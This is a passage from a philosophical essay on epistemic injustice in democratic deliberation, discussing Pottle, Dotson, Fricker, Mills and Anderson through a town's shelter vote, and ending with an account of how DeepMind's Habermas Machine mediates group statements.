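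Reforming the news would take years, and the town has to vote on its shelter now. For meetings in the meantime, Pottle recommends welcoming anecdotes, emotion and appeals specific to a group. He also suggests letting disadvantaged participants meet among themselves before they join a mixed discussion.

### Discussion as a source of concepts

That last suggestion raises an objection to Pottle, since people sometimes create a concept by talking. The women who named sexual harassment did so at a planning meeting, without anyone first reforming the press. Early in the article, Pottle claims that deliberation cannot correct flawed concepts unless someone addresses their sources. The women's success makes this claim look too strong. By the end he says only that deliberation is unlikely to repair the deeper flaws, which is easier to defend. The women had met because of the experience they wanted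 to name, whereas most people at a mixed meeting might never have felt the need for a name. The women's term also had to reach employers and officials who had not been in the room.

Protest can help a concept reach a wider public. Pottle describes how videos of police brutality and the Black Lives Matter movement forced news organizations and politicians to confront racial injustices they had long ignored. He cites Deva Woodly, who argues that the movement brought new concepts into political vocabulary.

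There is also evidence that deliberation can undo some of the damage done by mass communication. *Expressive Epistemic Injustice* (2024) describes a wrong that could persist even without testimonial or hermeneutical injustice, in which social forces systematically prevent people's stated wants from reflecting their own values and beliefs. The study measures this failure across several cases, traces it to symbolic manipulation by powerful actors, and concludes that citizen deliberation can remedy it. But bringing people's wants into line with values they already hold is a first-order change, the kind Pottle expects deliberation to produce well. For example, a person who values retribution might leave such a discussion demanding it more consistently.

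A defender of Habermas has a better reply. Pottle's own picture of how concepts would develop fairly is a long conversation in which everyone participates equally and others take up each contribution on its merits. This sounds very much like an ideal discourse that lasts for generations. The defender could therefore say that a discussion is fully ideal only if the earlier discussions that shaped its concepts were ideal too. This rescues the ideal as a definition, but makes it much harder to use. A critic of the shelter vote would have to work out what the residents would think if their whole society had developed its concepts on equal terms. (Whether a perfect reasoner could fill the gap without that history is a separate question.)

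### Which partiality is unjust

Every vocabulary makes some things easier to say than others. Pottle accepts this, so he cannot treat this partiality itself as the injustice. For example, someone who wants to bring back duelling has to argue against what most of his listeners take for granted, but nobody owes him a more sympathetic set of concepts.

Pottle objects to partiality when it comes from a history in which some people have regularly and arbitrarily lacked the chance to help revise the shared concepts, their exclusion matches other social disadvantages, and the resulting concepts help keep them marginalized. A concept is not unjust merely because powerful people find it convenient, and Pottle does not expect equal participation to end in agreement.

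Applying this criterion to retribution requires showing that prisoners have been excluded from the debate and that their exclusion helps explain why retribution dominates it. The exclusion is easy to show, since imprisonment keeps them out of the debate, but its effect is much harder to establish. Victims of crime might have defended retribution just as strongly if given more say, and so might some prisoners. Pottle offers no method for estimating what a more equal debate would have produced.

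The word "arbitrarily" is a further problem, because a committed retributivist could say that losing one's public voice is part of a deserved punishment and therefore not arbitrary. Pottle's best answer is that citizens have a claim to take part because they belong to a self-governing community, even if they have no new knowledge to add. Pottle can give this answer without first refuting retributivism, but a retributivist who thinks that a serious crime forfeits the claim will reject it.

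The criterion is easier to apply to institutions than to concepts. Researchers can find out whom a newsroom hires, whether it covers poor neighbourhoods only when there is a crime, and how accurately it portrays offenders. If they find a mechanism that excludes people, a publisher or government can try to remove it without knowing which concepts would have prevailed otherwise. This suits Pottle's purpose but helps the residents less when they vote, because they might learn that skewed reporting had shaped their idea of homelessness and still not know what idea they would have formed without it.

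## Dotson's account of silencing and what it says against the ideal

Pottle's remedies concern the vocabulary people bring to a discussion. Kristie Dotson, from whom he takes the idea of first-, second- and third-order change, pays more attention to the people listening. In *Feminists We Love*, an interview in The Feminist Wire, she traces her interest in silence to when she was fifteen and her family became homeless. Her older sister went to their grandmother, Dotson went to her father, and her mother lived in the car with the baby. Even people who were willing and able to help did not understand what help was needed. She tried to tell them, "but they didn't know how to listen", and eventually she stopped talking.

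Those people need not have been bullies or bigots. If well-meaning listeners can silence someone, then an ideal that frees speakers from coercion and gives them equal standing may still leave some speakers silenced. Dotson criticizes Fricker's theory rather than Habermas's, so a critic of the ideal has to work out the argument against it from what Dotson says about speakers and hearers.

### What a speaker needs from an audience

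Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, starts from the fact that a speaker needs listeners who are willing and able to take in what she says. Following the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby, Dotson counts an exchange as successful only if the hearer understands the words as the speaker meant them. Dotson calls it *epistemic violence* when hearers fail speakers because of pernicious ignorance.

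In Dotson's terms, ignorance is *reliable* when it follows from a predictable gap in what the hearer knows, so the speaker can expect to meet it again. It is *pernicious* when it harms someone in the circumstances. Residents who have always had a home will predictably know little about sleeping on the street, and their ignorance becomes pernicious when they vote on the shelter. They may have no prejudice. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, applies Dotson's ideas to medicine and describes the ignorance as non-culpable.

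*Testimonial quieting* occurs when an audience fails to recognize a speaker as a knower. Negative stereotypes are among its main causes, as Warman explains, so many cases of quieting, such as Tom Robinson's trial, are also cases of testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. A defender of the ideal can remove such cases by supposing that the audience isn't prejudiced.

That leaves listeners who have never thought of the speaker as a source of information. The residents might ask the shelter's manager how well it works, and then listen to the man who sleeps there only as an example of someone in need. He has the same right to speak as the manager, but this does not make anyone treat him as an informant. The principle that only the better argument should count is of limited help, because the residents have to take his word for much of what he knows. They can examine an argument for themselves,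 but when he tells them why some people would rather sleep outside than come in, they have to accept that he is in a position to know.

### Smothering, coercion and competence

A quieted speaker at least says what she has to say. In *testimonial smothering*, she cuts her testimony down to what the audience has shown that it can handle. Warman sets out the three circumstances in which Dotson thinks this typically happens:

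1. The testimony is *unsafe*, meaning that the audience could easily fail to understand it, and *risky*, meaning that a misunderstanding could produce false beliefs that do social, political or material harm.
2. The audience has shown the speaker that it is not competent to receive this testimony.
3. The incompetence follows, or appears to follow, from pernicious ignorance.

Dotson's example draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. A black woman in the United States may consider speaking about domestic violence among African Americans. Her listeners could easily take her account of particular acts as evidence about African Americans in general. Some women say nothing to avoid reinforcing the stereotype, and their silence often harms the victims of the violence.

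Competence, in Dotson's sense, involves understanding what one hears and noticing when one does not. Someone with no training in physics can be a competent listener at a lecture on theoretical physics if she follows some of it and knows which parts she has not understood. The residents therefore need not have been homeless themselves to hear the man from the shelter properly, but they do need to notice when they don't understand him.

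Habermas's rules forbid internal as well as external coercion, and Warman describes smothering as a coerced withholding of testimony. A defender of the ideal can therefore fairly say that a discussion in which anyone smothers her testimony is not yet ideal. But it is not obvious how to remove this kind of coercion. If a tenant keeps quiet because his landlord might evict him, taking away the landlord's power to evict ends the coercion. The woman in Dotson's example, however, may face no threat from anyone in the room. She holds back because her listeners are likely to misunderstand her, and she will keep holding back for as long as that is likely.

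Making misunderstandings harmless would also relieve the pressure. Suppose she speaks at a closed meeting whose members cannot repeat what she says or act on it. Her testimony is still unsafe but much less risky, so she may decide to give it. Her listeners might still believe what she feared they would. The smothering has ended, but they will not learn what she was telling them until they become competent to understand it.

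Warman, following an argument by Beecroft, thinks that Dotson's second condition is too strict, because a speaker can reasonably expect incompetence from people who have not yet shown any. She may know how the public usually talks about the subject, or have learned what to expect from people in the hearer's social position. She might therefore withhold her testimony even from a competent audience if she cannot tell that it is competent. If this is right, an ideal audience has to show its competence before she testifies, and Habermas's rules of speech do not cover that.

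Warman's own case comes from medicine. About 30 per cent of women worldwide experience violence from an intimate partner at some point, according to World Health Organization figures he cites. Research suggests that most women who experience domestic abuse would not volunteer it to a doctor, though many would prefer the doctor to ask. Some medical bodies recommend routine screening, which explicitly invites patients to speak. But many women who do disclose abuse meet disbelief, blame or criticism, and Warman argues that the prospect of this helps to explain why others keep quiet. A woman may also say nothing because she fears her partner, and a more competent doctor would not remove that fear.

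Warman suggests widening the first condition to include harmful things hearers do, as well as false beliefs they form. McWilliams (2024), in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*, likewise shifts the focus from whether audiences understand and believe testimony to how they react to it. A doctor might believe a patient completely and then raise the matter with her husband. The patient therefore needs more from the doctor than the ability to understand her.

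Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describe smothering as a kind of paternalism, because the speaker interferes with the audience's inquiry for the audience's benefit without consulting it. This fits Dotson's example badly, because the woman is protecting herself and her community from the audience. Their description does show that the audience loses something it might have used, and probably never finds out. A critic reading the transcript of the meeting would see no sign that anything was missing.

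### Concepts that an audience declines to use

Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, warns that people who set out to identify epistemic oppression can end up perpetuating it, and she takes Fricker's book as her main example. Fricker describes two kinds of epistemic injustice, one caused by a hearer's prejudice and the other by a gap in the shared stock of concepts. Dotson objects that this scheme is closed, because it treats these as the only kinds and so leaves out a third, which she calls *contributory injustice*. Here the speaker has the concepts she needs, which a marginalized group has already developed, but the hearer willfully refuses to use them and so prevents her from adding to what people know.

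Mason (2011) argues in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* that Fricker is wrong to describe the dominant group's concepts as "collective", because this hides the alternatives that other groups have already offered. A gap in the dominant vocabulary might mean that a marginalized group cannot make sense of its own experience, or that the group understands its experience very well while members of the dominant group are ignorant of it and are to blame for their ignorance.

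Pohlhaus (2012) calls this second possibility *willful hermeneutical ignorance* in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*. A person's social position affects what she notices, but she has to make sense of it with concepts she shares with others. People in dominant positions can refuse concepts that grew out of lives unlike their own, and so go on misunderstanding or ignoring whole parts of the world. Pohlhaus thinks Fricker's reading of Tom Robinson's trial overlooks this. Black people in the town could presumably have explained at once why an innocent man in Robinson's position would run from the house, but the jurors had lived near them for years without using that knowledge.

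Fricker partly answers Mason with her later definition of the collective resource, under which a group can understand its own experience perfectly and still suffer hermeneutical injustice. This addresses Mason's point about who understands what, but not her point about blame, since Fricker says that hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator.

Some of this ignorance may well be innocent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson draws on a *shared reality bias*, the tendency of people who often meet to converge in how they see the world. This bias helps people work on a problem together. But when groups live apart along lines of inequality, it leaves the better-off group unable to understand the other, even if nobody has refused to. Anderson recommends integration as a remedy, which seems more promising for people who have never encountered a concept than for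 those who have dismissed it.

Contributory injustice is less of a problem for the ideal than smothering is. A listener who refuses to try out a speaker's concept does not coerce her or take away her right to speak, and he might even appeal to the rule that anyone may question any assertion. But he cannot seriously question a claim until he understands it, so a defender of the ideal can say that the listener has let something other than the better argument decide the matter.

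This still requires a way of distinguishing refusal from disagreement. If the residents learn how people at the shelter describe their situation, see why, and conclude that the description is wrong, they are disagreeing, which the ideal permits. A reasonable test is whether they could apply the rejected concept to a new case roughly as its users would. Someone who cannot has probably not considered the concept, even if he sincerely believes he has.

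### Three orders of exclusion

Dotson later sorted these failures into three orders of change, according to how much people would have to change to correct them. She takes the three orders from research on organizations by Jean Bartunek and Michael Moch. *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique* (Dotson 2018), an abridged French translation of her article "Conceptualizing Epistemic Oppression", defines *epistemic oppression* as persistent exclusion that hinders a person's contribution to knowledge, which includes helping to revise shared concepts and standards when they need it.

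To illustrate them, she adapts Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners chained since childhood see only shadows on a wall. In her version, the prisoners sit in a row, and those in the middle and on the right are prejudiced against those on the left.

In **first-order exclusion**, the other prisoners give the people on the left less credibility than they deserve. The group already values credibility but applies that value badly, as in testimonial injustice. The main obstacle to correcting this is *epistemic power*, because people with more credibility than they deserve may have to give some of it up.

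**Second-order exclusion.** Since nobody has believed the people on the left, the common language has developed around what everyone else sees and has no word for certain shadows visible only from the left. The group needs new concepts, as in hermeneutical injustice. Power is again the main obstacle, because the existing concepts serve most of the prisoners well and it is hard to convince them that anything is missing.

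In the cave example of **third-order exclusion**, unseen carriers bring the prisoners' food, always from the right. The prisoner at the far left is the only one who has never heard a voice on her left, which suggests to her that the cave is bigger than the others suppose. She can say so clearly, but the others may call her a liar, think her mad or laugh at her, because accepting what she says would mean revising much of what they believe about their world.

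Dotson explains the third case by the *resilience* of the prisoners' whole system of knowledge, which includes their concepts, habits of thought, attitudes to one another as knowers and much that they take for granted. She borrows the term from ecology, where it measures how much disturbance a system can absorb before its structure has to change. She does not regard resilience as a fault in itself, because without some stability people could not learn anything about their world or even tell that their beliefs needed to change. But the same stability lets the prisoners absorb a true report without learning from it.

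They cannot easily discover this by examining their own system, because they have to use that system to examine it. They are likely to find only the faults their assumptions allow them to see, and may come away more confident than before. To end the exclusion, they would have to believe the prisoner fully, accept drastic changes in their concepts, and recognize what in their way of life has kept them from taking in her report. Dotson says the prisoner's testimony cannot bring this about on its own, and admits that it is unclear what would.

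For this reason, Dotson calls third-order oppression *irreducible*. The chief obstacle to ending the first two orders is unequal power, which has social and historical causes, while the chief obstacle to ending the third is the resilience of systems of knowledge themselves. Rogers rejects this distinction in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*. Dotson had already conceded that someone with immense social and political power might be able to fight all three orders, but she thinks resilience would still be the hardest part of fighting the third.

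This dispute matters to anyone who uses an ideal of equal speech. If third-order exclusion comes down to unequal power, people who had enjoyed truly equal standing for long enough might overcome it, and the ideal would need little addition. If Dotson is right, participants could be equals in every respect and still fail to take in what one of them knows. The cave cannot settle the dispute, since Dotson says that she is analysing a concept rather than trying to show that such oppression exists, which is why she does not use real-life examples.

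### A standard written in one group's terms

Suppose a woman from a travelling family attends the meeting about the shelter. The council counts her as homeless, but she says she has a home that moves, and that the town makes trouble for anyone who does not stay in one place. The residents listen politely and add travellers to the list of people they must find beds for.

Pohlhaus gives a real example with the same structure. In a passage quoted in the online glossary entry *contributory injustice*, she considers remedies that extend an existing system to a new group of workers, such as treating maternity leave as a kind of disability leave. She argues that these remedies are based on a misunderstanding of the problem, and that solving it may require people to give up some of the system's basic assumptions.

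A critic might now check the meeting against the ideal. The woman was free to speak, nobody frightened her, she and the others could question one another, and the residents responded to what she said. A critic who also divides people into the housed and the homeless would probably find nothing wrong. The critic could report that the woman objected, but would be unlikely to notice that the residents had answered a different objection. To that extent, a meeting can satisfy a standard written in one group's terms even when a third-order exclusion takes place. Requiring full information does not solve this, because whoever specifies the information has to describe the woman's situation in some set of terms.

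Habermas's rules do allow the woman to keep saying that the residents have misunderstood her. Dotson has no reason to dismiss this advantage, because she thinks people can check their beliefs only against other people's perspectives, not from a place outside all points of view. The residents would therefore have to learn of their mistake from someone like this woman. But the right to repeat an objection is not much use if the listeners deal with it in the same way each time.

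Dotson's account also faces a serious difficulty, because from within the group, a person who suffers third-order exclusion can look exactly like a person who is mistaken. Somebody who told the residents that the shelter was a front for foreign spies would also be laughed at, and might also complain that the residents could not see past their assumptions. Readers know that the prisoner at the far left is right about the cave because Dotson designed it, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a real town. If many people in a similar position independently report the same thing, and the town has a long record of ignoring them, that is some evidence of exclusion. It can justify a second look at what they say, but it falls well short of proving them right.

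### Competent hearers as part of the ideal

Defenders of the ideal can reply that they never meant it to consist only of rules about speaking. Habermas already requires each participant to adopt everyone else's perspective, and a person who managed this would be a competent hearer. Fricker's account of a virtuous hearer supplies some of the detail. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her, this hearer is alert to the possibility that a speaker is struggling because the shared concepts have a gap, rather than because the speaker's thought is confused. She raises her estimate of the speaker's credibility to compensate, listens patiently and looks for further evidence. When she lacks the time for that, she keeps an open mind.

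This is a good reply. The woman in Dotson's example would have much less to fear from an audience of such people, especially if she knew what they were like, and few of them would dismiss a concept without trying to use it. But the reply makes the ideal much harder to apply. Unlike an equal right to speak, an audience's competence depends on who is speaking and what they have to say. The same residents might understand the landlord perfectly and the travelling woman hardly at all. Nobody could call their discussion ideal without considering what each speaker was trying to tell them, and the speaker is usually the best judge of whether the others understood.

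It also makes the conclusion of an ideal discussion harder to predict. A philosopher who shares the residents' assumptions can stipulate an audience that understands the travelling woman, but he has only his own competence to draw on when he tries to imagine how that audience would respond.

In *A Cautionary Tale*, Dotson criticizes the all-or-nothing view that people must either eliminate epistemic oppression entirely or do nothing about it. People can ask hearers to do better without expecting perfection. Of the two skills in her account of competence, noticing that one has not understood is probably easier to acquire, because a hearer can use it without already having the speaker's concepts. If the adults who wanted to help Dotson's family had noticed that they did not know what help would look like, they could at least have kept asking.

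## The view that actual deliberation should be repaired instead

At their next meeting, the residents could act on Dotson's advice about noticing what they have not understood, without first imagining a perfect meeting. Several philosophers think work on unjust discussion should always begin with the faults of real meetings. They would have the town find out why its residents discount the man from the shelter and then change the cause. On this view, nobody needs to know what the residents would have agreed to under ideal conditions.

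### Mills's objection to ideal theory

Charles Mills made the best-known case for starting from actual injustice in *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005). He was writing about theories of justice in general, above all Rawls's, rather than about deliberation. Every moral theory appeals to ideals by telling people how they ought to behave, which Mills accepts. He says ideal theory is distinguished by its "reliance on idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". An ideal theorist describes a society with no history of oppression, in which institutions work fairly and people obey just rules, and asks which principles would suit it.

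Mills thinks this leaves out the oppression that a theory of justice has to explain. In the United States, centuries of white domination help to determine who owns property, who goes to prison and whom a jury believes. A theory that starts by assuming away this domination has no account of how it works, so it offers little guidance on how to end it. Ideal theorists also tend to assume that people see their society clearly and that oppression has no lasting effect on how they think. Tom Robinson's jurors, as Fricker reads them, are a counterexample. Mills calls the method ideological because neglecting oppression helps to preserve existing inequalities of power.

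Mills accepts that every theory has to simplify. He objects to idealization that assumes something false, not to abstraction, which only leaves details out. A record of how long each person spoke at the shelter meeting omits nearly everything that happened there, but it doesn't falsely show that they all spoke for the same time. Mills also defends highly abstract concepts such as "patriarchy" and "white supremacy" because they describe how real societies work.

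Kong (2017), in *“Non-Idealizing Abstraction” as Ideology*, doubts that such abstractions are as safe as Mills supposes. Oppressed people differ in power among themselves, and those differences affect whose experiences a theorist treats as typical. For example, an account of homelessness based on the shelter's users would miss women who sleep elsewhere because they fear the men there. Theorists therefore have good reason to ask whose lives an abstraction describes, but an account corrected to include these women would still be an abstraction.

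Leif Hancox-Li objects to the whole line of criticism. He argues that a model makes no claim about the actual world, so a philosopher who imagines a society without racism has not denied that racism exists. This answers the charge that such models are false, but not the charge that they neglect facts like racism. Anyone who wants to use the model to advise a real town has to add the missing facts and some account of how they arose. Still, Mills's charge is about ideal theory as such, and examples of ideal theories that have helped to protect the powerful would not show that every ideal theory must do so.

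### Training the hearer

Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls *testimonial justice*. A hearer who has it corrects her opinion of a speaker for the effect of prejudice, much as Fricker's virtuous hearer allows for a missing concept. With practice, the hearer may come to make this correction without thinking.

In a 2015 article, the philosopher Susan Dieleman applied Fricker's ideas to deliberation. Feminist critics such as Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser had complained that theorists secured *formal* inclusion, the right to attend and speak, but neglected *substantive* inclusion, which also depends on how others respond. Dieleman argues that Fricker's concepts help people detect failures of substantive inclusion and design discussions with fewer of them. For example, an observer who knew about credibility deficits would check how others responded to the remarks of the man from the shelter,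 as well as whether he attended.

*Epistemic Justice and Decolonial Intersectional Futures in Deliberative Democracy* describes a possible failure of this kind in Norway. According to the article, the Sámi Parliament, which represents the country's indigenous Sámi people, gave the authorities concrete proposals for a new Education Act to ensure that Sámi children learned their languages and cultures. The authorities left out its expertise, and the Sámi Parliament withheld its consent. The article calls this hermeneutical domination, in which a majority dismisses what a minority says and then conducts the discussion in its own terms. The outcome alone would not prove it, because a government can understand a proposal and still reject it. Better evidence would be that the authorities could not have said what the proposals were for.

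Dieleman also asks who should become a virtuous hearer, and whether the duty applies in every part of life. Sorial (2022), in *Deliberation and the problems of exclusion and uptake*, answers that it applies to everyone, but most of all to socially privileged speakers, whose race, class or gender gets their words recognized regardless of what they say. Sorial argues that they should train themselves to correct prejudiced judgements and also *facilitate* fair discussion by listening, knowing when to keep quiet, and objecting when others interrupt or patronize someone. A landlord at the shelter meeting might stop a friend from talking over a tenant, who would take some risk by objecting.

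The proposal gives the work to the people who can do it most easily, but they have had little reason to notice the problem. Sorial acknowledges Amy Allen's worry that unequal power shapes people's sense of themselves, so that they struggle to step back from their own beliefs. An intervention can also go wrong if the landlord speaks for the tenant. Dieleman's idea of a *deliberative expert*, whose job is to secure both access and uptake, avoids some of this by giving the task to a trained person. Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, doubts that the virtue of testimonial justice is the right remedy at all, given the other kinds of testimonial injustice philosophers have identified since Fricker's book. Carmona wants a more "dialogical" remedy that does not leave everything to the hearer's private correction.

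### Anderson's case for changing institutions

Fricker accepts that institutions have matching duties but treats the ethics of individuals as primary. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, puts institutions first for a large class of cases. She distinguishes *transactional* injustice, which happens in a particular exchange between people, from *structural* injustice, which comes from the way a society or institution works, as with the out-of-date list of expert witnesses.

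In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”* (2012), John Christman discusses the causes of epistemic injustice Anderson has in mind. Hearers judge credibility by markers such as qualifications, which some groups have much less access to. People also favour their own group, which can be harmless or even useful until segregation magnifies the effects. Because of the shared reality bias, the views of people who seldom meet then drift apart.

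A hearer can contribute to all of this without being prejudiced. Suppose the residents trust the shelter's manager over the man who sleeps there because she has a diploma and ten years' experience. Those are sensible grounds, and a resident who examined her reasons would find little to correct. But if the town's worst schools serve its poorest neighbourhoods, thousands of such judgements will give poor people less credibility than they deserve. Asking each resident to adjust would be unreliable, because few can see how their habits connect with where people live and went to school. Anderson therefore recommends integrating the people and institutions that carry out inquiry. Pottle applies the same reasoning to the news media.

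Anderson says that structural remedies can "enable individual virtue to work", and she does not want institutions to replace it. Christman adds that structural remedies also depend on individual virtue. In the United States, many white people have resented affirmative action because they do not share the reasons for it, which has made it less effective. Similarly, if the town reserved seats on its housing committee for people who have been homeless, the other members could still ignore them. Christman goes further and suggests that a policy may lack legitimacy if it has no connection with the values of the people who must follow it. This claim is riskier because it could let those who benefit from an injustice veto its correction, though he limits it to policies that are entirely disconnected from those values.

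### Designing a citizens' assembly

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, usually selected at random, who study an issue, discuss it with the help of facilitators and make recommendations. Its organizers make many decisions that a philosopher describing an ideal discussion can ignore, and several of these decisions affect who is heard.

If the council asks an assembly whether to close the shelter, members may never discuss rents or evictions. Curato and colleagues (2021) counted 120 such forums in Europe since 2000, and only 13 per cent had an open agenda. When organizers leave out a topic, they silence testimony about it before anyone could disbelieve it, and they remove an occasion for developing and spreading concepts. But if the agenda is completely open, the most confident members may choose the topics. Organizers could reduce that risk by drafting the question with people who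 use the shelter.

An expert panel of housing officials is likely to explain homelessness in officials' terms. Inviting specialists who know the concepts homeless people use would help, and organizers can find some of these specialists through social movements. But if an assembly hears a professor interpret the lives of people in the same room, it may conclude that those people cannot speak for themselves. Marginalized groups often have good concepts for their own experience, so it seems better to invite their members as informants unless a concept really is missing.

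**Storytelling.** The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg found that members of marginalized groups are more likely to express emotion, give personal testimony and tell stories. Listeners tend to regard such contributions as subjective. Young therefore wanted deliberation to welcome narrative and rhetoric as well as formal argument. But allowing stories does not make listeners take them seriously. Listeners must trust the narrator and work out what one life implies about a policy, and an emotional story may confirm a stereotype such as the hysterical woman. Facilitators can help by asking participants what a story would mean for other people in the same position.

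Women speak less than men in formal discussions, and people who speak less have less influence. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) ran experiments that varied both the number of women in a group and its voting rule. Under majority rule, the gap in participation and authority disappeared when women were numerous. When women were few, they had much less than a fair share of the discussion under majority rule, but the gap disappeared if the group had to decide unanimously, presumably because nobody could then outvote them. This evidence is unusually good because the researchers changed the conditions themselves, but it concerns gender, and the effects may differ for other groups.

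The facilitator can make up for some of these faults. A passive facilitator only enforces turn-taking. A moderate one moves the discussion along and might return to a point the group ignored. An active one also contributes, for example by introducing a concept nobody has mentioned. Only the active facilitator does much about a hermeneutical gap, but members may resent being steered. Facilitators also have prejudices of their own, and none of them can make members listen.

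In *Multiple Infra-Mini-Publics*, Poama, Wagenaar and Bloks propose dividing an assembly into smaller groups that discuss the same question separately before everyone meets to rank the options and decide. They argue that this leaves fewer opportunities for epistemic injustice. The benefit probably depends on how organizers form the groups. If five of a hundred members have been homeless and the organizers form ten groups at random, at least five groups will have nobody with that experience, and the others may have only one person with it. Putting the five together would let them compare experiences first, but the rest of the assembly would not hear from them until everyone meets. Anderson's preference for integration therefore conflicts with the case for separate meetings, unless the assembly leaves enough time for both.

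### Wants that do not match people's values

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, political scientists at the University of Canberra, look for injustice in what people ask for. Suppose a resident cares about helping people in trouble and believes the shelter does this, but demands its closure after a campaign for "safe streets" has made closing it a symbol of concern for children. The others might believe him, and he might have all the concepts he needs, yet his demand would not express his own values and beliefs.

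*Expressive Epistemic Injustice* measures this kind of mismatch. In an earlier conference paper, *Chronic epistemic injustice*, Dryzek and Niemeyer define the two sides of the comparison as a person's or group's "subjective dispositions", meaning values and beliefs, and their wants, which people express as preferences or reveal through behaviour such as voting.

Measuring the mismatch requires separate evidence of people's views and their preferences. In the town, a researcher might ask residents how far they agree with various statements about homelessness, have them rank the options for the shelter, and score how well the rankings fit the answers. If she did this before and after an assembly, a closer fit afterwards would suggest improvement. Dryzek and Niemeyer report some mismatch in every case they examined. They call it an injustice rather than a common human failing because people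 experience it to different degrees, and those with the most are likely to be disadvantaged in other ways.

*Expressive Epistemic Injustice* concludes that its "deliberative cure", discussion among citizens, makes collective decisions more likely to meet the standards by which people would call a decision good. Related work suggests that discussion has measurable effects. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, in *How Deliberation Happens*, found that an index of deliberative reason rose in the vast majority of 19 forums. But an assembly also gives its members briefings and several days to think, so a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show how much of the change comes from discussion.

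Even a real cure would reach only the people in the room, while powerful actors went on manipulating everyone else, so Dryzek and Niemeyer mention more demanding structural changes as well. The measurement may also miss people whose concepts are unfamiliar. If all the statements divide people into the housed and the homeless, a travelling woman cannot accurately record what she believes. Her answers might still fit her ranking perfectly, and the researcher would find no misalignment.

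### Whether repair needs the ideal

People need some idea of how something should work to repair it, so a defender of idealized deliberation can say that Mills and the others rely on the ideal they reject. Rawls claimed more generally that ideal theory is the only basis for systematically understanding more pressing injustices. He used a perfectly just society as a benchmark for judging existing institutions and a target for reforming them.

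The ideal seems unnecessary as a benchmark. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. We can compare meetings in the same way. Suppose a woman at one meeting suggests renegotiating the shelter's heating contract, and everybody ignores her until a man repeats the suggestion. At another meeting, the group discusses it when she first makes it. The second meeting treated her better. That judgment relies on the norm that the credit a suggestion receives should not depend on who makes it, but we can make it without describing a discussion that is perfect in every respect or deciding whether such a discussion would keep the shelter open.

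The critics therefore share a norm with defenders of the ideal. Mills could readily admit this, since he never objected to norms. Habermas could accept most of the remedies too, because he did not offer the ideal speech situation as a design for meetings. The real disagreement is with anyone who would decide what the town should do by working out what its residents would ideally agree to. *Ideal Theory* argues that theorizing about perfectly just worlds has no bearing on what to do here and now, and would replace that project with a search for the best response to present circumstances. When people can change a bad situation, the situation gives them an objective.

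The ideal is more plausibly useful as a target. Small improvements can lead to a dead end, as when an argument about innocence reduces support for executions but leaves belief in retribution as strong as before. Reserving seats for "homeless residents" might similarly give the man from the shelter a hearing while making it harder for the travelling woman to reject the category. A picture of the final goal could help the town foresee this, but only if it included the concepts people would use in a just society, and nobody has such a picture. The town would do better to choose reversible reforms and ask the people affected what each one has made harder to say.

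Comparing two meetings also cannot always show which is better. An active facilitator may get a quiet speaker more attention but leave the others feeling that someone has managed their discussion. Choosing between a meeting with this facilitator and one without requires deciding how much each effect matters. A perfect discussion would neither overlook the quiet speaker nor make the others feel managed, so imagining one doesn't help decide which fault to tolerate.

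Missing concepts are the hardest case for proponents of repair. Christman considers people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb that they feel is not part of their body. Some say the medical profession has not properly heard them. They may have a genuine interest for which society still lacks a vocabulary, or an unusual wish that gives them no claim on anybody. Christman takes no side, and he points out that until the question is settled, a doctor cannot tell whether refusing them is insensitive. Proponents of repair also cannot compare the hospital with one where everyone already has the right concept, because no such hospital exists.

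Researchers can still compare some of the injustice between clinics. One clinic might dismiss these patients in five minutes, while another asks enough questions to restate the request in a way the patients accept. Researchers can also check whether the profession has a record of ignoring similar complaints, which is close to Christman's suggestion that hearers should learn from past patterns of silencing. A hospital could therefore start listening to such patients better before it knows whether to operate.

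## The view that machines can listen and represent more fairly than people

A hospital needs doctors with time and patience to understand its patients, and a citizens' assembly needs trained facilitators. These people are scarce and bring their own prejudices. Some researchers think a language model could do part of their work, and do it more fairly.

Supporters of this view first argue that a model can read far more than people can. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out that public meetings favour people with time, confidence and a talent for speaking, at the expense of working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. A council can invite everyone to write in instead, but someone must then read thousands of comments. A model can group, summarize and translate them, and help people put into words what they struggle to say, and each extra participant adds little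 to the cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a partial solution to the old problem that discussion gets shallower as more people join.

A model also has no position in the town to protect. It does not rent from the landlord or want his approval. People who enjoy more credibility than they deserve may resist giving it up, as Dotson warns, but a model has none to lose. (It may still have absorbed prejudices from the text it learned from.)

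Supporters add that researchers can inspect a model more thoroughly than they can a human chair. They can rerun it with one contribution left out, compare the results, and retrain it if the difference looks unfair. Organizers can also use it to raise the concerns of people who are absent.

### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*, the best-known attempt to build such a mediator. The system is designed to write a statement that the members of a small group will endorse. The members never talk to one another, as if a mediator were seeing each of them in a separate room.

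The machine combines two language models. A *generative model* writes statements, having learned from statements that earlier groups rated highly. A *reward model* predicts how a particular person would rank those statements, judging by what that person has written. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. **Opinions.** Each of about five participants privately writes a paragraph giving a view and usually some reasons for it.
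2. **Candidate statements.** The generative model writes 16 possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. **Predicted rankings.** The reward model predicts how each participant would rank the 16.
4. **Aggregation.** The machine treats the predicted rankings as votes of equal weight and picks a winner. It uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting in which near-copies of a statement do not split the vote.
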